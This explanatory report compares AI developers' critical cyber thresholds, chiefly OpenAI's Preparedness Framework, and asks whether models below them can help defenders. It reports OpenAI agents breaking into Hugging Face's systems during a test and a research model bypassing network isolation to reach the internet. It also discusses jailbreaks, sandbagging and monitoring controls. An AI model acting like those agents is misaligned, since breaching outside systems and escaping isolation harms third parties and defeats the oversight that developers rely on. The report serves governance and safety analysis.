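# Critical cyber thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, and whether a model can help defenders while staying below them

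## What is a critical cyber threshold?

A critical cyber threshold is a level of hacking ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model promises exceptional precautions. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, describe these levels in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it must have. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework and its top level Critical. Roughly, a model is at Critical if it can turn unknown flaws in many well-defended systems into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI judged in June 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical, and in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did.

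Defenders want much of the same ability because they need to find flaws before attackers do. An invented case can introduce a few computer security terms that help show how far the two sides' needs overlap.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a small company sells a program that hospitals use to open scanned letters. Years ago, a programmer forgot to make it check part of each incoming file, so someone could send a file that makes a hospital's computer do what the sender chooses. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Nobody at the company has noticed it, so no fix exists. That makes it a zero-day, so called because the company has had zero days to fix it.

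A researcher reads the code, suspects a flaw, and makes a file that crashes the program. The crash shows the flaw is real but gives her very little control over the program. With much more work, she might write an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to get something an attacker would want.

Even if she hijacks the letter program with a good exploit, she cannot reach the patient records, because the hospital runs the program in a sandbox, a walled-off compartment with few privileges. She would need to exploit another flaw to get out of the sandbox, and perhaps one more to gain an administrator's powers. Several exploits joined in this way are called an exploit chain. A hardened target is a system with strong, maintained defences, such as a current web browser or a well-run company network. Exploits against hardened targets are scarce. In the first version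 of its framework, OpenAI (2023) cited that scarcity as a reason to worry about models that could produce them.

Our researcher is honest, so she reports the flaw privately to the company and includes the file that triggers it. The company writes and distributes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. The flaw stopped being a zero-day when she reported it, but each hospital stays exposed until it installs the patch, and attackers can use the patch as a hint about where to look. OpenAI did much the same with 81 serious flaws that its model GPT-6 Cyber found in the Firefox browser. It gave Mozilla, which makes Firefox, its evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

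Until the researcher sent her report, nothing in her work showed whether she was a defender or an attacker. An attacker would have read the same code and made the same file. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that defence and offence often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. A defender may even want the finished exploit to persuade a sceptical company that the flaw matters, help an overworked team decide which flaws to fix first, and test whether the patch works.

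After finding a flaw, a defender gets it repaired, while an attacker keeps it secret, chooses victims, moves from machine to machine inside their networks, looks for anything valuable and tries to stay undetected. When OpenAI wrote its first thresholds, it left finding individual vulnerabilities out of the list of attack skills for its lowest risk level, reasoning that harm comes mostly from building an exploit and using it against a target.

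The line is less clean in practice. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, carry out many of the later steps of an attack. But much defensive work has no close equivalent in attacking, so a model could be very good at analysing the traces of a break-in and poor at carrying one out. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes access tiers for defenders whom the company has vetted. The tier it recommends to most of them covers incident response, malware analysis and checking patches, as well as searching for vulnerabilities.

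### How a safety framework runs

Companies' frameworks differ, but METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, found that they have much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists shared features including an intention to test models' full capabilities, a timetable for the tests, conditions for halting development, and some form of oversight. OpenAI's current framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), starts with a threat model, followed by a threshold, an evaluation, a set of safeguards, and a decision.

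A threat model describes how an AI model could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most hacking falls well below that threshold, including hacking that ruins a business. OpenAI also tracks only dangers that it can measure, that people could not already have caused with the tools of about 2021, and that take effect immediately or cannot be undone.

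Thresholds express the threat model in terms of what a model can do. OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In hacking, such a model would remove bottlenecks that limit attackers, making familiar attacks far more common. The Critical threshold applies to a model that would open a new kind of route to severe harm, one without ready precedent. The concern is that someone acting alone could break into military or industrial systems.

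OpenAI begins its evaluation with automated tests, and for each it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. Human experts can follow with slower, more thorough testing. Testers want to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses requests. This is called elicitation. OpenAI accepts that any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it. Testers can therefore show that a model is at Critical by watching it do what the threshold describes, but to conclude that it is below Critical, they have to trust that they failed to get more out of it because of the model's limits and not because of their methods.

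Safeguards limit the harm from an ability that a model still has. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models, meaning models that do harm nobody asked for. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

OpenAI makes the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation based on all the evidence rather than a single score. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. Outside testers may take part when OpenAI chooses to involve them.

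That arrangement leaves a lot to judgement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's first reading of the 2025 text, called it clearer than its predecessor but underspecified. It objected that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which makes the document "[not] much of a commitment". The objection seems fair on that point, since OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and its own advisory group assesses what is sufficient for each release.

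### Ability, safeguards and harm

A model's capabilities are easy to confuse with what its safeguards let a user obtain and with the harm that follows. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds concern only the capabilities. A model that could write a whole exploit chain against a hospital but refuses when a user asks for it still has that capability, even though the user gets nothing and the hospital is unharmed.

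A model can score low on a hacking test because it refuses the tasks, even if it has the skill to complete them. In results from November 2026 on RemoteExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed none, ETV Bharat reported. Astra refused them all. Testers had run it in the form available to users under Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's access tiers for defenders. OpenAI rates both models Critical, so treating Astra's zero as a measure of skill would greatly underestimate it. To avoid this mistake, evaluators remove the refusals before they judge a model against a threshold.

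OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers (separate programs that screen for abuse), monitors accounts, and gives more access to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. None of these layers is completely reliable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures measure only the models' trained refusals. Classifiers and monitoring could still stop requests that a model fails to refuse.

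The same layers also block people with legitimate purposes. Many defenders have run into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for vetted users. OpenAI trained it both to refuse less, which changes what users can obtain, and to do better at specialised tasks such as finding zero-days, which changes what the model can do.

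Harm depends on much besides the model, including who uses it, how well the target's owners defend their systems and how fast they install patches. In December 2025, Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the brute-force attacks made possible by long-running models "would be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). He had an interest in saying so, and he was describing one kind of attack. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, models working through long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test that OpenAI was running.

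A developer can lower the risk from a model without making the model weaker, as OpenAI says in its framework. Refusals cannot put a model below Critical, because "below Critical" means that the model met neither condition of the threshold when testers had largely removed its refusals.

### OpenAI's cyber levels since 2023

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, kept ability and safeguards less separate, since good safeguards could lower a model's risk score. It had four levels, from Low to Critical, and scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. OpenAI called these early thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

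Version 2, published in April 2025, dropped the Low and Medium levels, defined the remaining two by a model's ability, and moved the judgement of safeguards into a separate report. Under these rules, a model can be at Critical and still be on sale. Axios wrote in December 2025 that models at Critical are unsafe to release publicly, but nine months later OpenAI released one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

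The cyber levels were mostly theoretical for well over a year, until models' scores began to climb. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though every new model might reach the High level. The first model it treated this way was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released two months later.

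| Model | Date of the rating | OpenAI's cyber level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | Critical |

These ratings do not all reflect the same kind of finding. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, after more tests, it said that Astra met the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that GPT-6 Cyber already had its Critical rating when it went to a small group of vetted customers.

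The thresholds themselves may also change. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely set in 2023.

OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol has state-of-the-art performance on cybersecurity tasks, and offers it to defenders, but maintains that it lacks the abilities that Critical describes. Both claims could be true, even though a model that gets better at finding flaws for defenders also gets better at the first half of an attack. Defenders often have advantages that attackers lack. They may have the source code and permission to test, and they can have a person guide the model and check its work. Many of them only need to find and repair a flaw, which doesn't require a chain of exploits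 that runs unaided against a hardened target.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a limited period in which defenders can strengthen their systems before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. If a model below Critical can do most of what defenders need, they can use that period without waiting for proof that a model at Critical is safe for them to use.

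## What does OpenAI's Critical threshold require, and what follows when a model reaches it?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can either write working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's High threshold, the level below Critical, covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale. The model could do this by carrying out whole attacks automatically on targets that are "reasonably hardened". It could also do it by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are "operationally relevant", which presumably means useful in a real attack.

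Both definitions come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still linked to when it announced Astra's rating in September 2026. These definitions revise the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The table paraphrases both versions.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Unaided, the model finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and writes proofs of concept for them; or it carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy that someone supplies | The model removes bottlenecks on attacking at scale, for instance by automating operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws |
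| Critical, first condition | Unaided, the model finds and writes working zero-day exploits of every severity, in all software projects | The same, but in many hardened, real-world critical systems |
| Critical, second condition | Given only a broad goal, the model devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets | Unchanged |

### What the words of Critical leave open

OpenAI does not define the main terms in either condition, so a lot depends on how its evaluators read them.

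OpenAI doesn't give a number for "many" or a way of counting. Breaking one browser isn't enough and breaking dozens of unrelated products is, but it isn't clear whether five flaws in one browser count once or five times. The expert-led tests that OpenAI described when it rated Astra covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI evidently took success there, together with benchmark scores, as a sign that Astra could do the same elsewhere. That inference is reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, but it means that OpenAI judged Astra to meet "many" by predicting how it would do on systems that nobody tested.

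"All severity levels" refers to the way security teams grade flaws, from nuisances to those that give an attacker complete control of a machine. OpenAI does not name a grading scale. A model has to find the most severe flaws to qualify, so finding many minor ones is not enough. Read literally, the phrase also requires exploits for the minor flaws, though it's hard to see why anyone would keep a model below Critical for lacking those.

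The exploits also have to be "functional". In the earlier example, the researcher's file that crashed the letter-opening program would not count, but an exploit that took control of it would. OpenAI gives no success rate, time limit or budget for either condition. The word "can" therefore covers both a model that succeeds once in a hundred expensive attempts and one that succeeds every time for a few dollars, though the first is a much smaller threat.

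One difference between the two levels is that Critical refers to "hardened" targets and High to "reasonably" hardened ones. The 2023 text's example of a high-value exploit against a hardened platform is a zero-click attack on an iPhone, which works without the owner opening or tapping anything. An up-to-date phone therefore counts as hardened. A company network with good software and careless staff is harder to classify.

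OpenAI worries about attacks on military and industrial systems and on its own infrastructure. If only these counted as "critical systems", evaluators would need access to them or to faithful copies, and the threshold would be harder to reach. In Astra's case, OpenAI relied on a browser and an operating system as targets, so it seems to also count software that critical systems depend on.

Under the condition "without human intervention", testers may give the model tools and start it off, but may not rescue it. The condition doesn't specify whether choosing the target, restarting a stalled run or confirming that a crash is worth pursuing counts as intervention. OpenAI's plain-language summary of September 1 is looser, describing a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed one hint a day would fit the summary but fail the original condition. This difference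 matters for defenders, who can usually have a person give the hints.

The word "novel" in the second condition is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's examples of novel operations involve new zero-days or new methods of command and control, which is how an attacker directs machines already taken over. If a single new zero-day made a strategy novel, a model could reach Critical by using one such flaw against a few hardened targets. The first condition would then be nearly redundant, and its word "many" would hardly matter.

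OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, points to a stricter reading. It restates the substance of High and Critical as Tiers 2 and 3, with examples of each. A model at Tier 2 can already show "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws, so a new flaw alone should not be enough for Tier 3. The plan as a whole would have to be novel. The Tier 3 examples fit that reading, since they describe a model that directs its own campaign, adapts to strong defences and sustains the operation without people. It is still unclear whether an attack that combines familiar techniques in an unusual order would qualify.

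The goal itself is easier to interpret. In the hospital example, a person might ask for the patient records without supplying a plan for getting them. By contrast, the 2023 definition of High covered a model that could carry out a detailed strategy but had to be given one. OpenAI dropped that contrast in version 2.

### Critics of the wording

The change from "all software projects" to "many" systems made Critical easier to reach. On a literal reading of the 2023 text, a single program that the model could not break would have kept it below Critical. In version 2, OpenAI still refers to exploits for "all software" when it explains the danger. The new High threshold also looks easier to reach, because "reasonably hardened" targets are weaker than the hardened ones in the 2023 text.

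AI Lab Watch criticized version 2, calling the High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold "extremely high". Its main worry about High was the emphasis on automation. A model might make human attackers far more effective well before it automated anything, and OpenAI might not count it as High even though it would be dangerous.

The complaint about vagueness stands, although the text of High gives OpenAI some room to answer it. Automation follows the word "including", so a model could in principle reach High by removing bottlenecks some other way. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes this a little more explicit, because its description of Tier 2 begins with the substantial help a model gives to small organisations. But OpenAI then describes the same two kinds of automation and gives no measure of how much help would be substantial.

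OpenAI rated a model Critical less than seventeen months after publishing version 2 of its framework, so the threshold was not out of reach. The problem is that the level below it, High, covers a wide range of capability. It includes a model that can only just automate attacks on moderately defended networks and one that can break a current browser with a few hints from an expert. The framework sets the same standard of safeguards for both, even though the second is far closer to what Critical describes. OpenAI can still choose stronger safeguards for the more capable model, and says it has strengthened them with each launch since February 2026.

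AI Lab Watch did not think the stakes were especially high for hacking, at least when a developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. It expected small-scale misuse to come to light before large-scale misuse. That is somewhat reassuring about misuse by customers, but it doesn't address the risk of a model breaking out during the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

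A more precise definition would also have a drawback. If OpenAI had defined Critical in 2025 as a score on a particular test, models might have come to score near the maximum before anyone learned whether the score tracked real danger. Loose wording lets experts respond to what they find, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure decide afterwards what the threshold meant, so the procedure for applying it matters a great deal.

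### How OpenAI reaches a rating

Before release, evaluators run automated tests on every model the framework covers and compare the scores with preset warning levels, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that might affect how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

The group can then find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive, in which experts try to draw out the dangerous ability or outside evaluators run slower, more expensive studies. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it can instead conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend nothing further.

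That last option allows the group to decide on the basis of an automated score alone. The tests measure only proxies for the ability that OpenAI cares about, so a badly chosen indicative threshold could let a dangerous model through without an expert examining it. The group may order a deep dive when scores suggest that a model is nearing Critical, but OpenAI does not require one. A high score does not prove that a model has reached the Critical threshold. The group is also supposed to consider how sound the tests were.

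OpenAI tests a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, and that may be a separate variant built for testing, so safeguards cannot bring a model below Critical. OpenAI considers safeguards at the next stage, when it prepares a Safeguards Report and the advisory group decides whether the remaining risk is small enough.

In 2023 OpenAI planned to run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it calls "flawed" in version 2. AI Lab Watch explained that safeguards tend to hold when a tester simply asks for something forbidden, but to fail against a user who knows how to get around them. A low score on the safeguarded model would therefore be weak evidence about what such a user could get the model to do.

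OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes removing dangerous knowledge, either by filtering the training data or by removing it from a trained model. If that worked, it would reduce the ability itself, and a lower test score could accurately reflect the change. Evaluators would have to make sure that the knowledge was gone and not just hard to reach.

Models may also do worse on a test than they could, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. AI Lab Watch proposed similar caution for all test results. Because testing gives only a lower bound on ability and safety decisions need an upper bound, it suggested adding a buffer to every result, equal to an estimate of what better testing might have found.

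OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins" but does not give their size. OpenAI also says there that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This practice still affects how models near a threshold are rated, because doubt counts towards the higher rating.

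Apart from the board, everyone who applies these rules answers to OpenAI's leadership. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. AI Lab Watch advised readers to expect OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubted that the board would successfully object. The board's power is a check on paper, but outsiders can't tell how often the board uses it.

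### When another developer goes first

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it as well as OpenAI has promised to protect its own. Attackers could then use the other model, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm than before. The framework covers this in a section on marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds to what already exists.

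To make this adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. To help prevent a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The adjustment affects only safeguards. If a rival released an unprotected model that met the Critical conditions, an OpenAI model with the same abilities would still be at Critical, but OpenAI could apply less strict safeguards to it. Strong competition alone does not permit the adjustment, because a rival with comparable safeguards does not trigger it.

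AI Lab Watch approved of the idea with reservations. It did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but it thought a public admission would be better than a quiet retreat. Even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to establish that it was more protective, because it knows its own safeguards in detail but sees little of anyone else's. OpenAI did not invoke the section when it announced Astra's rating, and argued instead that Astra's own safeguards reduced the risk far enough.

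### The promised halt and what OpenAI did

If a model reaches Critical, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The appendix illustrates safeguards only for High, so as of April 2025 the Critical standard had not yet been defined.

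OpenAI first slowed down for another reason, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in.

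OpenAI partially paused Astra on August 7, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. Work that already met the stricter security requirements continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. At a security conference that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

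Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. Some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Under the new requirements, OpenAI isolated the most dangerous work so that one compromised component could not by itself open a path to the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) the model produces. If the system raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly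 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI had no such monitoring in place for the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The framework calls for extra safeguards on any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so those safeguards depend on good forecasts.

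On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI rated Astra at Critical on September 1 and began releasing it on September 3.

This may or may not count as the promised halt, depending on how strictly one reads the instruction. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra once it believed the model was at Critical. If OpenAI followed its own practice of treating a model that might have crossed the threshold as having crossed it, it reached that point in early August. However, work that met the new controls never stopped, and the largest run had resumed before OpenAI announced the rating.

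The more generous reading emphasizes that OpenAI had to halt only "until" it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it did so piece by piece, letting each kind of work resume once the new requirements were in place, and it described the restart in much the same way. This reading is defensible, and the delays were costly. But OpenAI never published a document that identified those requirements as the Critical standard, so an outsider cannot compare what it did with what it had promised.

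OpenAI came closest to setting a standard for safeguards in the September 1 announcement, which gave two aims. Safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly stop malicious users from doing what the Critical threshold describes, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These aims are sensible, but they don't include a failure rate that OpenAI would accept or a test that the safeguards have to pass.

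### Whether a written standard followed

By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework it promised in August, or a separate written standard for safeguards at Critical. It therefore failed to update the framework before a model reached that level, which it had expected to do.

On September 20, a research model in training bypassed OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This incident, rather than a new rating, prompted the stop, which was broader than the one in August.

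A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called its proposals early guidelines and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

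OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. These rules go well beyond version 2, and they apply to training, where the Critical threshold was supposed to make the most difference. OpenAI presented them as its general approach to managing frontier models and did not tie them to that threshold.

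Around the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the industry agree on a series of capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is more precise than the terms "many" and "novel", but it tracks general ability, so a developer would still need another way to tell whether a model can break into a hardened system.

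## How do other developers and the law draw the line?

OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do with little or no human help. Google DeepMind and Meta focus more on how much a model adds to the harm people can do. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for hacking. Rules in California and the European Union describe the harm developers must assess, but each developer still decides what level of ability should trigger precautions.

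The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of this industry group has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The group admits that thresholds for those threats are hard to set and evaluate, which may be why the published ones differ so much.

### What Google DeepMind and Meta measure

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has one threshold for hacking, called Cyber uplift level 1. Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do. A model reaches the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold doesn't require the model to work alone, so a model could reach it even if a human expert did most of the attack.

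Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. A new model could therefore reach the level even if attackers could get similar help from an older one. The company considers rival models later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, the company may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk.

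Google DeepMind's cyber definition doesn't specify an attacker, though its definition for chemical and biological weapons refers to people with low to medium resources. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that cover the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Google DeepMind says it has developed scenarios for each type of risk, but its published threshold for hacking is a single sentence.

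Meta publishes more of its reasoning. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April. The framework starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that could lead to them. Three of the outcomes concern cybersecurity.

One is an attack that AI has made much easier or cheaper and that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In Meta's scenario, the target has security typical of its kind, and the attacker might hold a company to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets. Such targets are easier to attack than the hardened systems in OpenAI's Critical threshold, and far more common.

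Another outcome is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, again with large-scale harm. It covers flaws that would take an expert team an average of a month or more to find. This gives evaluators something to measure, unlike the word "many" in OpenAI's threshold. But it is hard to estimate how long people would have needed to find a flaw that a model found first, and that time doesn't show how hard the flaw is to exploit.

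The remaining outcome is large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. A model could contribute by running thousands of fake accounts or moving stolen money past the checks meant to stop it. Neither requires finding a software flaw, so OpenAI's cyber thresholds would not cover either.

Meta's framework includes only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. Long-running fraud does not clearly meet the last test because victims lose their money over weeks or months, though Meta could reply that much of it cannot be recovered. The scenarios include state and non-state attackers with high or low skill, but Meta withholds the detailed steps for security reasons.

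### What happens when a model reaches the level

Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. Meta must then add safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release. Its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, usually based on tests of the model without its safeguards.

Meta rates a model Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario. It also does so if releasing the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the setting where it plans to use the model. Under this second criterion, two equally capable models could get different ratings, because Meta might be able to reduce the risk from one that it offers to a few vetted customers, but not from one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.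 At OpenAI, by contrast, neither the safeguards nor the release plan affects the rating.

Under version 1.1, Meta looked only at whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario, and promised to stop development if a model reached Critical and the company could not mitigate the risk. Substantial contribution is a lower bar, so version 2 should cover more models. Meta has dropped the promise to "stop", but still says it will continue developing a Critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It will protect a Critical model's weights from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply at High, the less dangerous level.

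Before releasing a model that reaches its cyber level to outside users, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case and have an internal governance body accept the remaining risk. It must also secure the model's weights against theft at its Security Level 2+, or judge that other protections are adequate. This standard is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, lists the new standard as one of the two main changes in the April update.

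Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model. It does not recommend stronger security, arguing that defenders could automate their own work, society could adapt, and the extra measures would slow innovation. This argument depends on defenders adapting quickly enough, and the framework gives no estimate of how long that would take.

Google DeepMind's cyber level does not require safeguards against misuse during internal use or further training. This gap is significant because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Another part of Google DeepMind's framework partly covers it by promising to assess internal use of models that might evade human control. Those assessments depend on a model's stealth and awareness of its situation, not on how well it can hack.

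The other main change in April was that Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misalignment, but not hacking. A model just short of the cyber level therefore triggers no special duties, and its risk counts as acceptable under the framework. As partial protection, the company sets an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches the cyber level, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards to models below that level.

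The framework does not identify any model that has reached Cyber uplift level 1. Meta's ratings of its Muse Spark models don't clearly show how well the models can hack. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found elevated risks before safeguards and acceptable risks after them. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates a version with more reasoning power as "moderate or lower risk", partly because of safeguards carried over from Muse Spark. Meta's framework also gives that rating to models that are harmless enough without safeguards.

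An outside test is more informative. According to Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Muse Spark solved four of six hard or expert-level exercises at least once. In longer scenarios, it sometimes broke into a system but could not complete a full attack.

### Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February and has revised it four times since, without adding a threshold for hacking.

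Anthropic's safety policy is meant for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company uses separate documents to address legal definitions of catastrophe, which can involve much less damage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it asks governments to regulate hacking as one of four catastrophic risks. These positions are consistent only if "catastrophic" means something less extreme in the proposed law than in the safety policy.

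The omission became important with Claude Mythos Preview, because no cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to limit access to the model. Anthropic relied instead on its usage rules and on decisions about who could use the model. It gave Mythos Preview, for defensive work, to its partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's safeguards restrict activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as developing ransomware, and some that defenders need, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on some of its models.

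Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document published in December 2025 to meet California's new law, does cover hacking. It sorts models into tiers of ability for several risks, including cyber offence, and explains how the company limits those risks. It applies to Anthropic's frontier models generally, including the successors to Mythos Preview. Because of this document, Anthropic, a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, now fits the group's description of its members.

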